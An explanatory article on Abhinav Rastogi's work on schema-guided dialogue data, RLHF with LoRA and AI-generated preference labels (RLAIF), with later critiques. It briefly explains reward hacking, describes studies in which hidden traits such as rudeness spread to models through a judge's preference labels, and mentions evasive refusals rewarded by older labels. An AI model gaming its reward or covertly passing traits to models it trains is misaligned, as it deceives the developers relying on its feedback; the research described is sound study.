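# Abhinav Rastogi and reinforcement learning from AI feedback

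## Rastogi's career, from dialogue data to training from human feedback

Abhinav Rastogi is a machine learning researcher who worked at Google, first on dialogue systems (programs that carry out tasks such as booking a table by conversing with the user) and later on training language models from feedback. This training uses judgments of a model's answers to make the model more likely to produce the kind of answer the judges favoured. Human judgments take time and money to collect, and Rastogi co-authored two papers that replace them with automatic ones. In the first, on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF, 2023), a language model picks the better of two answers, a job developers usually give to people. The second introduced OmegaPRM (2024), a method for grading the steps of mathematical solutions without human annotators. Both papers bear on how much of the human labelling in AI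 training machines can take over, and how much quality suffers when they do.

### Career and authorship

Abhinav Rastogi's author page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing research, begins in 2016 with *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding*. He was the third of its six authors, who included Samuel Bowman and Christopher Manning. By 2017 he had turned to dialogue state tracking, which means keeping a running record of what the user wants, such as the city, the date or the number of seats. Most of his papers over the next six years concern conversation, and from 2021 to 2024 he co-edited the proceedings of a yearly workshop on conversational AI.

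Much of the RLAIF team had worked with Rastogi on dialogue systems. Harrison Lee, the first author of the RLAIF paper, had written with him about how to describe a new service to a dialogue model. Samrat Phatale joined them on a 2023 paper about systems that recommend films or products in conversation, and Sushant Prakash co-wrote a 2022 paper with Rastogi about tracking the people and places that speakers mention. Rastogi is tenth of eleven authors on the RLAIF paper (he was last of eight on an earlier version) and last of twelve on the OmegaPRM paper. The last author is often a senior member of the team, but author order is weak evidence of who did what.

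His present employer is uncertain. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) lists him under Google DeepMind, as the eighteenth of nineteen authors. An Abhinav Rastogi is also listed as an author of *Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral AI's first reasoning model, but he may be a different person. Interviews, talks or posts in which Rastogi discusses AI risk or alignment are hard to find, and papers written by a team don't show what one member thinks.

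### The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset

Before his work on feedback, Rastogi helped reduce the large amount of labelling that dialogue systems required from people. An assistant such as Google Assistant has to work with many web services, and new ones keep arriving. Developers of older dialogue systems fixed the list of services in advance, and adding one usually meant collecting and labelling new conversations. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) proposed that each service supply a schema instead, and introduced a dataset for training and testing models that use schemas.

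A schema lists what a service can do (its intents) and the pieces of information it handles (its slots), each with a description in ordinary English. It also states which slots the system must fill before calling the service. One payment service in the dataset, for example, has the intents MakePayment and RequestPayment and a slot called "amount". If a user asks to send a friend 20 dollars, the model should recognise MakePayment and set the amount to 20. *An End-to-End Dialogue State Tracking System with Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) notes that a user who then requests money will have a different amount in mind, so the system has to clear its record when the intent changes.

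Because the schema is part of the model's input, the same sentence can produce different records for different services. Two flight services may use different names for the departure city, and one may have a slot for the number of stops where the other has a yes-or-no slot for direct flights. A single model handles both by matching the user's words to the descriptions. In principle, it can also handle a service that was not in its training data.

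The Google dataset's training set has 16,142 dialogues with 329,964 turns, covering 26 services in 16 domains such as hotels, banks and events. It has 214 slots. MultiWOZ, the best-known earlier dataset, had 8,438 training dialogues in 7 domains, with 24 slots. With the development and test sets included, the Google dataset covers 45 services in 20 domains.

Rastogi and Khaitan (2019), in *Introducing the Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset for Conversational Assistants*, recount that the team first had two people act out each conversation, one of them as the assistant, and then had crowd workers annotate the result. Getting consistent annotations this way was difficult, so the team reversed the order and began with the annotations. Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, had earlier tried the same order on a smaller scale,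 with 3,000 dialogues about cinema tickets and restaurant tables. Rastogi was the fourth of seven authors on that paper.

The simulator starts from a scenario of up to five intents, such as finding a restaurant and then ordering a taxi to it. Two programs, one acting as the user and the other as the assistant, exchange abstract actions such as INFORM(location=Oakland). The assistant program can query a service only when it has a value for every required slot, which rules out conversations that the real service could not support. Templates turn each action into a stiff sentence ("I want to eat in Oakland"). A crowd worker then rewrites the whole dialogue in natural English, repeating the slot values exactly.

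The annotations therefore took little extra work. The simulator supplied the active intent, the dialogue state and the assistant's action at each turn, and the rewriting didn't change them. Workers had to copy the slot values exactly so that a text search could find where each one appeared in the sentence. People still wrote the schemas, the templates and the final wording, but nobody had to read a finished conversation and work out what the user wanted.

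People often make mistakes when recording the dialogue state. In *MultiWOZ 2.2*, Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) changed the recorded state in 17.3% of user utterances in the human-annotated MultiWOZ dataset, which another team had already corrected once. Most of the changes added a second wording for a value that was already right ("6 pm" beside "18:00"), but 3,128 turns held values with no basis in the conversation up to that point. A year later, in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) still found many wrong annotations. After they cleaned the validation and test sets, all eight models they tested scored much higher.

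There is a strong case that the simulated data is labeled accurately, but it rests on how the data was generated. Rastogi and colleagues call errors rare but give no count. The case that the conversations are natural is weaker because, as Shah and colleagues concede, a simulator produces only the turns its builders thought of. They argue that reliable coverage of ordinary requests matters more for a consumer chatbot than surprises do. Rastogi and colleagues used the conversation patterns of earlier datasets as a guide, but they ran no side-by-side comparison of naturalness.

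The team kept some services out of the training data to test whether a model can work from a schema. Four domains (alarms, messaging, payments and trains) occur only in the development or test sets. *PyTOD* (2025), a later paper on dialogue systems, reports that 77% of the test dialogues involve a schema that was not in the training data. The team's baseline used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn the descriptions into vectors that it could compare with the user's words. It got every slot right in only 25.4% of turns. The figure was 62.0% for the weather service, which it had seen in training, and 8.6% for car rental, where the test service was new.

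The baseline scored 57.7% on the unseen alarm service but only 18.9% on a property service it had trained on, so familiarity with a service did not fully explain its performance. Rastogi and colleagues attributed most of the gap to slot values that were absent from the training data. The baseline's simplicity also caused much of the failure. Google used the dataset for a competition, which 25 teams entered. The system in *An End-to-End Dialogue State Tracking System with Machine Reading Comprehension*, which added hand-built language features, reached 86.5% on the same measure.

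### RLHF in three stages

The simulator could supply labels because each label was created before its sentence. There is no such shortcut for deciding which of two summaries is better, because somebody has to read both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for getting as much as possible out of such judgments, and Sidahmed and colleagues describe it in three stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it to imitate good example answers for the task. The resulting model is the baseline for comparison and the starting point for reinforcement learning.

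The second stage produces a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Its training data are preference labels. For a given prompt, annotators see two answers and mark the better one. Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer deserves. It only has to score the preferred answer above the rejected one, and training does this by minimising the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

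where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value of σ is the probability, according to the reward model, that an annotator would prefer the first answer.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1, σ(−1) would be about 0.27, and the loss would rise to about 1.31. The correction to the scores would also grow, from about 0.27 to 0.73, because its size is one minus the probability given by σ. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, because only the difference between them matters.

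In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards answers with higher scores. People don't judge the answers at this stage. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and it was trained on a limited range of answers. If the policy's answers move far outside that range, it may learn to produce text that scores well but is poor or even gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking.

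The usual guard is a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Sidahmed and colleagues have the policy maximise

(1 − β) × reward − β × KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

averaged over the policy's own answers. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To estimate it, one takes answers that the policy has written and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they are under the policy than under the SFT model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The constant β sets the price of drifting, and for the summarization experiments it was 0.05.

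In an example with invented numbers, one policy has an average reward of 2.0 and has drifted 10 units from the SFT model. Its total is 0.95 × 2.0 − 0.05 × 10, or 1.40. A second policy has an average reward of only 1.8 but has drifted 2 units, so its total is 1.61 and training favours it. However, the penalty lowers the total for every departure from the SFT model, including departures that people would like.

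People therefore usually provide both the example answers for the first stage of RLHF and the preference labels for the second. RLAIF uses a model's preference labels instead of people's. Sidahmed and colleagues tried to reduce a different burden of RLHF.

### Cheaper RLHF with LoRA

Reinforcement learning on a large language model requires holding several models in memory at once: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT model for the penalty, and a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect. Training also takes more memory than running a model, because common training algorithms store extra numbers for every weight they adjust. The 2024 paper, which first appeared under the name PERL, examines how much low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can reduce this memory use.

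LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the correction can be the product of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 4 and one of 4 by 4,096. Together these hold 32,768 numbers, or 0.2% as many. The inner dimension, here 4, is the rank. Sidahmed and colleagues attached such matrices to every attention projection (the matrices that govern how a model relates the words of a text to one another) in the reward model, the policy and the value model. On text tasks, less than 0.1% of all the weights were trainable. After training the reward model, one can add the correction to the original matrices once, and the model then runs like any other.

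The experiments covered six datasets. Anthropic's harmlessness data has 42,000 comparisons in which crowd workers chose the less harmful of two replies. The Stanford Human Preferences data is based on Reddit votes. One comment counts as preferred to another only if it has more votes and has not been visible for longer. A third dataset has 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The fourth covers summaries of text-message conversations, for which the team reused the reward model from the Reddit posts. The last two concern operating Android apps and answering questions about images. The models were three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and, for the images, Gemini Pro.

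The table compares full tuning, which trains all the weights, with LoRA on the largest of the three PaLM 2 models. Reward model accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with the labels in held-out data. A still larger model, PaLM 2 L, judged the policies. For helpfulness and summaries, the policy score is the share of answers that PaLM 2 L preferred to a baseline answer. For the other two tasks, it is the share that PaLM 2 L judged harmless (harmlessness) or correct (app control).

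| Task | Reward model, full tuning | Reward model, LoRA | Policy, full tuning | Policy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76.6% | 78.7% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Helpfulness | 83.2% | 82.2% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 78.7% | 79.7% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Message summaries | (reused) | (reused) | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| App control | 93.1% | 91.8% | 81.6% | 86.4% |

LoRA raised accuracy on the image questions by 3.9 points over the SFT model, while full tuning raised it by 5.5.

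Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA performs on par with full tuning, which seems fair for the larger models. The table slightly favors LoRA because each of its policy scores is the best of four ranks, but using rank 16 throughout changes only the harmlessness figure, to 96.4%, and leaves the overall result intact. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, however, the score on Reddit summaries fell from 48.4% with full tuning to 31.7% with LoRA, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the shortfall as marginal.

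The judge's accuracy also limits how precise these results are. On a check of 50 examples, PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels 77.2% of the time for summaries and 90.7% for harmlessness. That is accurate enough to show that reinforcement learning improved on the SFT model, whose harmless rate was 75.5%, but not to determine whether LoRA gains or loses a point or two. The test data was also similar to the training data, and Sidahmed and colleagues leave open how well the results apply to other data.

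LoRA's savings were larger for the reward model than for the policy. Reward models trained with LoRA needed 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full tuning and trained 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. In the reinforcement learning stage, LoRA needed 74% to 80% of the memory and was 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. The gain was probably smaller there because much of each step is spent generating and scoring answers, which LoRA does little to speed up.

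LoRA reduces the computation needed for training but doesn't change the feedback data. The reward model for Reddit summaries learns from the same 92,000 human comparisons whether training adjusts all of its weights or fewer than one in a thousand.

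## The RLAIF paper: a model's labels in place of human preferences

Nine months before the RLAIF paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already used a language model for part of the annotators' work. In *Constitutional AI*, they trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. A language model then compared pairs of answers from this fine-tuned model, using one of 16 written principles for each comparison, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The team trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons, but also on 135,296 human comparisons of which answer was more helpful.

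Crowd workers rated the new assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI labels, because other things differed too. Bai and colleagues started reinforcement learning for the new assistant from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, but started the other from a plain pretrained model. They had also changed the raters' instructions, so the raters judged the assistant trained on human labels by a standard that those labels did not reflect. The older labels probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while the new raters were told to prefer replies that explained the objection.

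In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared a model's preference labels with human ones. In conference slides titled *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave the main question as "Can RLAIF replace RLHF?" The first version of the paper, from September 2023, covered only summarization. The final version, also titled *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and added helpful and harmless dialogue, as well as a variant called direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF) that needs no reward model.

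### From a prompt to a preference label

The AI labeler, the language model that supplies the feedback, is a general-purpose model with no special training for labeling. For summaries, its prompt begins with instructions like those a human annotator would get, covering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The prompt then gives a Reddit post and two candidate summaries, and ends with a request to explain which summary is better.

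Lee and colleagues add the labeler's explanation to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=", and run the labeler a second time. This time they take only the probabilities that its next word is "1" or "2", and scale them to add up to one. If, for example, "1" had a probability of 0.60 and "2" had 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the first summary would get 0.75 and the second 0.25.

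The order of the summaries can affect the labeler's choice, so the team repeats the procedure with the two swapped and averages the results. Suppose the labeler again favors the summary shown first, but only by 0.55 to 0.45. The summary that was originally first now gets 0.45, which, averaged with its earlier 0.75, gives 0.60. The other summary's average is 0.40.

A labeler that judged only content would pick the same summary in both orders, so its choice would change position when the summaries were swapped. The largest labeler, PaLM 2 L, instead chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for the middle size, PaLM 2 S, and 56% for the smallest, PaLM 2 XS. When the largest model chose the same position twice, it was the first in 94% of cases, whereas for the smallest it was the second in 99%. With a single order, many of the smallest model's labels would have reflected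 little more than a summary's position. Averaging the two orders cancels much of this bias but doesn't show which summary is better, so these pairs probably end up with labels near 0.5 that teach the reward model little.

The reward model trains on the averaged probabilities without rounding them to a plain win or loss. If d is the first summary's score minus the second's, the loss for a label of 0.60 and 0.40 is

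−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals 0.6, a gap of about 0.41 between the scores. With labels of 1 and 0, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, even if the labeler's probabilities had been close to even. Bai and colleagues had found that graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when their labeler reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came close to 0% or 100%, and they had to limit them to between 40% and 60%.

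### How often the AI labeler agreed with people

To choose a prompt for each task, Lee and colleagues measured labeler agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI labeler and the human annotator picked the same answer. The best prompts reached 78.0% for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, compared with 50% for guessing.

Asking the labeler for reasoning raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. Worked examples in the prompt helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, even though the team had hand-picked them for quality. Averaging over 16 randomly varied explanations also lowered agreement, to as low as 72.8%. Labeler size mattered more than prompt wording. Agreement on summaries was 73.8% with PaLM 2 S and only 62.7% with PaLM 2 XS.

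The researchers who collected the summary comparisons estimated that human annotators agree with one another on 73% to 77% of them. The AI labeler's 78% agreement therefore looks as good as a person's, but the comparison may favor the AI because Lee and colleagues measured its agreement only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably easier.

These tests also used human labels, about 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. Lee and colleagues describe RLAIF as an alternative that "does not depend on human annotation", which is true of the labels that train the reward model, but they used human labels to choose the prompts. RLAIF still needs far fewer human labels, since the full summary dataset is many times bigger.

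### Scoring answers without a reward model

In d-RLAIF, the AI labeler rates each answer from 1 to 10 as soon as the policy has written it, and the rating serves as the reward. The prompt lists the qualities to consider, such as factual accuracy and coherence. Lee and colleagues take the probability of each possible rating, scale the ten probabilities to add up to one, and compute the expected score

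s = Σ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the labeler would rate an answer 6 with probability 0.1, 7 with 0.3, 8 with 0.4 and 9 with 0.2, the answer's expected score is 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8, or 7.7. The last step rescales this score to between −1 and 1. If the scale is converted linearly, so that 1 becomes −1 and 10 becomes 1, the reward is 2 × (7.7 − 1)/9 − 1, or about 0.49. Using the whole distribution makes the reward finer than a single rating would be. For example, another answer whose most likely rating is also 8 gets a higher reward if the labeler puts more weight on 9.

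A reward model only approximates the labeler's judgment, and Lee and colleagues suggest that d-RLAIF may work better because it uses that judgment directly. A reward model also learns from a fixed set of answers, which the policy's own answers resemble less and less as it trains. The labeler's knowledge isn't limited to that set, which may also help.

The drawback of d-RLAIF is that it takes more computation, because the labeler has to rate every answer during training. In ordinary RLAIF, the labeling ends before reinforcement learning starts. A summarization run in the first version of the paper involved about a million answers. Lee and colleagues therefore used the small PaLM 2 XS as the labeler for d-RLAIF.

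### RLAIF against RLHF

The policy in every experiment was PaLM 2 XS, as were the reward models. For summaries, the SFT baseline was a copy fine-tuned on Reddit posts and their summaries. For dialogue, it was a copy trained to follow instructions in general. In the main RLAIF runs, PaLM 2 L labeled the same pairs of answers that people had labeled for RLHF. The two methods also started from the same model and used reward models of the same size.

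Three human raters assessed each item. For summaries and helpfulness, they ranked the models' answers without ties. The table gives the resulting win rates, each the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one model's answer to another's.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with same-size labeler over SFT | 68% | – |
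| d-RLAIF over SFT | 74% | 66% |
| d-RLAIF over RLAIF with same-size labeler | 60% | – |

RLAIF and RLHF improved on the baseline by nearly the same amount, and neither had a statistically significant lead when compared directly. Any real difference between them is probably small. Raters also preferred both models' summaries of the Reddit posts to human-written ones, choosing RLAIF's in 79% of cases and RLHF's in 80%.

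The two models may make different kinds of errors. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented details, such as an age the post's writer never gave, while the RLAIF model sometimes wrote less coherent or grammatical sentences. They did not count how often either happened.

For harmlessness, raters judged each reply separately, because many pairs were equally safe and hard to rank. They rated 88% of RLAIF's replies harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the SFT model's. This is the only task on which AI labels clearly did better, but the abstract of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes the two methods as comparable across all three tasks.

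That caution seems right. A harmless rate doesn't measure whether a reply is useful, and as Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless. The human labels also came from Anthropic's earlier data collection, which seems to have rewarded evasiveness. RLAIF's 12-point lead is over one set of crowd workers' choices, and better instructions to those workers might have narrowed it.

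### Can a model improve on its own feedback?

In the main experiments, a large model labeled the preferences used to train a much smaller policy, so the policy's improvement may have come from the larger model's abilities. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as both labeler and policy. The win rate over SFT was 68%, not significantly below the 71% with the large labeler.

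They don't count this as strict self-improvement. The labeler was the instruction-following version of PaLM 2 XS, while the policy started from the version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. In addition, other models had written the summaries that the labeler compared.

The d-RLAIF experiment on helpfulness does qualify. The policy started from the instruction-following version of PaLM 2 XS, and that exact model also rated the policy's answers. Lee and colleagues report in their slides that raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point in 66% of comparisons, versus 63% for ordinary RLAIF with the large labeler. A model can apparently recognise better answers than it usually writes, and training can use that ability to improve its answers. However, Lee and colleagues give no length-controlled figure for this result, and length had a large effect elsewhere.

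The small labeler worked surprisingly well given how poorly it agreed with people. Its agreement with human preferences on summaries was about 15 points below the large model's, yet the win rate over SFT fell by only three points. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from the large model, using prompts with 76.1% and 78.0% agreement. Raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, a sizeable gain for two points of agreement. These findings are hard to reconcile. Agreement may be a poor guide to how useful labels are for training, or results may vary a good deal from run to run. The policy trained with the better prompt beat SFT 67% of the time in this experiment, compared with 71% for the same prompt in the main one. Lee and colleagues say that two policies are too few for a general conclusion.

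### Length, reward model accuracy and mixed labels

Both RLAIF and RLHF produced longer summaries than the SFT baseline, averaging 164 and 161 characters against 132. Longer summaries can hold more of the post, and raters may favour them for that reason alone. To estimate the effect of length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which summary a rater will prefer from the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, the predicted win rates over SFT fell to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF.

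Correcting for length therefore removes more than half of each method's margin over an even split. The correction is rough because it assumes that the regression captures how length influences raters, and Lee and colleagues say that training the policies to write summaries of similar length would be a better test. The correction has little effect on the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, because their summaries were about equally long, but it weakens the claim that either method greatly improved on SFT.

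On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels also predicted human choices better, picking the preferred summary in 79.3% of held-out pairs, against 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. Some advantage is expected, because the held-out labels came from the same annotation project as the human training labels, and a model can learn the habits of a particular group of annotators. Raters still liked the two resulting policies equally.

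Lee and colleagues found no gain from combining AI and human labels for summarization, though a mixture might have been better than either alone if the two kinds of label contained different errors. Raters preferred the policy trained on both to the one trained on human labels alone in 48% of comparisons, or 46% after correcting for length. The team suggests other combinations that might still work, such as training on AI labels first and refining the result with human ones.

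On the Stanford Human Preferences data, neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the SFT model after the team corrected for length. The finding that AI labels can match human labels therefore comes from tasks where human labels helped.

The team also used a language model to help choose which checkpoints, or saved versions of a policy from training, the human raters would see. The model compared the checkpoints' answers with the SFT model's. The published win rates still came from human raters, but this selection could favour policies whose answers a language model rates highly, which might help RLAIF slightly more than RLHF.

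### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one. They used September 2023 prices for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 supplied the labels in their experiments. A prompt for the summary task averaged 830 tokens (words or pieces of words) at $0.03 per thousand, and the labeler's explanation averaged 61 tokens at $0.06 per thousand, for a total of about $0.029. Labeling each pair of summaries in both orders doubles the cost to $0.057, which they round to $0.06.

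Rastogi and his co-authors estimated the cost of human labels from the average price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post with its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label would cost about $0.67. At these rates, labelling all 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with the model.

The AI figure is probably too low. It covers one run of the labeler for each order, but the procedure needs two, one to write the explanation and another to read off the probabilities. The second run processes the prompt and the explanation again, at about $0.027. Including it would bring the price to roughly $0.11 a label, about a sixth of the human price. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they also left out the cost of setting up the AI labeler, the cost of training human annotators, and the difference in price between experts and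 crowd workers. The estimate also excludes the human labels they used to choose the prompts. Even so, AI labels would probably still be cheaper for a large dataset.

### Risks that Lee and colleagues name

Cheaper labels also reduce the cost of training a model for harmful uses, such as writing convincing misinformation or abusive content. Lee and colleagues think the best protection is to control access to powerful language models.

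Lee and colleagues also warn that an AI labeler can pass its biases into the preference labels, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them. A tie in the raters' overall preferences would not rule this out, because a policy can please most raters and still treat some group unfairly. They call for extreme caution in fields such as medicine, law and employment, where they argue that human experts trained to assign preferences carefully under strict policies should remain the "gold standard".

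## Later tests of whether AI feedback can replace human feedback

### Was the starting model too weak?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that RLAIF had looked effective because the SFT baselines it was compared with had learned from poor examples. Popular fine-tuning datasets contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback stage may only have made up for the weaker model's answers.

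To test this, they took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the usual method, they fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between GPT-3.5's answer and the fine-tuned model's. They then trained the model on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so, without a separate reward model. In the rival method, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, with no feedback stage.

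GPT-4 then judged each model on 805 instructions. AI feedback could raise the win rate by over ten points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, although it helped Llama 7B much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the feedback recipe for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the examples for the first stage, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude as teacher and labeler.

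This is surprising, since GPT-4 was both the labeler and the judge, with the same prompt for both jobs, which ought to favour a model trained on its preferences. Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. The labels followed true quality, but copying the teacher still gave better answers on average than learning from comparisons between the student's own answers, because the student rarely produced one good enough to be worth reinforcing.

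The objection affects the RLAIF paper's win rates over SFT but not its tie between RLAIF and RLHF, because both policies started from the same SFT model. For summarization, that model was fine-tuned on human-written summaries from Reddit. Raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to human-written ones like these, so better examples might have helped. Lee and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning the small model on summaries from PaLM 2 L, which might have closed much of the gap between SFT and RLAIF. Their experiment with a labeler the same size as the policy only partly answers the objection, because the instruction-following labeler may still have written better summaries than the policy.

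A stronger labeler can't easily explain the same-checkpoint result on helpfulness, because one model was both the labeler and the starting policy. Fine-tuning on that model's ordinary answers would have changed the policy little, yet raters preferred the policy trained on its feedback. This is one result with one small model, but it is evidence against a general claim that RLAIF works only when the labeler is stronger than the source of the fine-tuning examples.

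Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their finding to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so asking them for comparisons makes sense. For a language model, comparing can be more expensive than writing, because it has to read the prompt and two full answers. A developer with access to a strong model should probably try training on its answers before paying for its comparisons.

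### Biases that labels carry and judges miss

Another problem is that a model used as both teacher and judge can favor its own student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same small model on answers from different large models, then had the large models judge the copies against each other. For each judge, they calculated the percentage by which its win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. Their leakage score is the average of these two percentages. For example, if GPT-4o prefers its student's answers 60% of the time and Gemini prefers them 40% of the time, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that.

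The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with Mistral 7B as the student, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the problem doesn't arise with every pair. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Style and format seem to partly explain this. In a later test, paraphrasing the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

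Preference labels caused much less leakage than answers did, which is the most important result for RLAIF. The leakage score was 23.6% when students trained on the large models' answers, but 5.2% when they learned by DPO from the large models' preference labels alone. The findings also somewhat weaken Sharma and colleagues' case, because their judge was GPT-4 and the models that did so well had learned to imitate GPT-4's answers. Part of those models' success may have come from GPT-4 favoring its own style.

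Human raters made the final comparisons in the RLAIF paper, so leakage can't have inflated its win rates directly. It could have affected them only through the language model that helped choose the checkpoints. Leakage is a bigger risk in the LoRA paper that Rastogi co-wrote, because PaLM 2 L judged policies from its own model family. The comparison between LoRA and full tuning is still fairly safe, because any bias toward that family would have favoured both.

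Human raters offer less protection against traits that nobody thinks to look for. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, told that it loved a certain animal, then judged the lists. The preferred list was the one to which this judge assigned the highest probability relative to a neutral judge. Although the lists never mentioned animals, training on these choices increased the first model's stated preference for the animal, and reversing the labels reduced it.

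Subtracting a neutral judge's scores makes a hidden preference far easier to pass on, but ordinary AI labelers don't do this. Kim and Choi (2026) removed this step in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their students wrote invented syllables or numbers and learned only from a single judge's scores. Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs whose judges favoured different animals, and found that the preference had reached the student in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, task and animals. The shifts were small, and in several of these cases the student's choice of animal when asked hardly changed. When the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive text, however, the trait did reach the students' answers.

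This set-up resembles d-RLAIF, in which the policy also learns from a labeler's scores of its own answers. However, Kim and Choi's reward was the probability the judge assigned to the text, not a rating from 1 to 10, and their students had under two billion parameters. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. The same-checkpoint experiment, which is the RLAIF paper's best answer to Sharma and colleagues, is therefore also its experiment most like the conditions in which hidden traits spread. Raters who rank answers by helpfulness would be unlikely to notice such a trait.

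Human labels have biases too. Anthropic's older data, for example, appears to have rewarded evasive replies. Replacing people with a model exchanges one set of biases for another, so the choice depends in practice on which set a developer can detect and correct. Using a labeler from a different model family than the policy looks like an easy precaution.

### Sending the hard examples to people

People and models now agree often enough on average that most labels hardly need a human annotator. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on 300 random pairs. Models agreed with people about as often, and in the best case 90.33% of the time. The models agreed with each other over 90% of the time, but they may make the same mistakes, in which case checking one model against another won't reveal them.

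*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the model prefers an answer and the probability that people do. Collecting more AI labels averages out random noise but doesn't remove this bias, so correcting it requires some human labels.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Microsoft, proposes a way to choose which pairs humans should label. A language model first labels every pair. The team trains a reward model on those labels, then sorts the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer labelled as better. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of the rest and is probably right. If the gap is near zero or negative, the language model may have mislabelled the pair.

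Suppose three pairs have gaps of 3.0, −0.2 and −2.5. The first label stays, and the second pair goes to a person. The third conflicts so strongly with the general pattern that the method reverses its label without human review. The method then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and the ones that looked safe, and repeats the process. It relies on the labeler being right about most easy cases. As a check, people review a sample of the pairs with the largest gaps, under 0.1% of the data.

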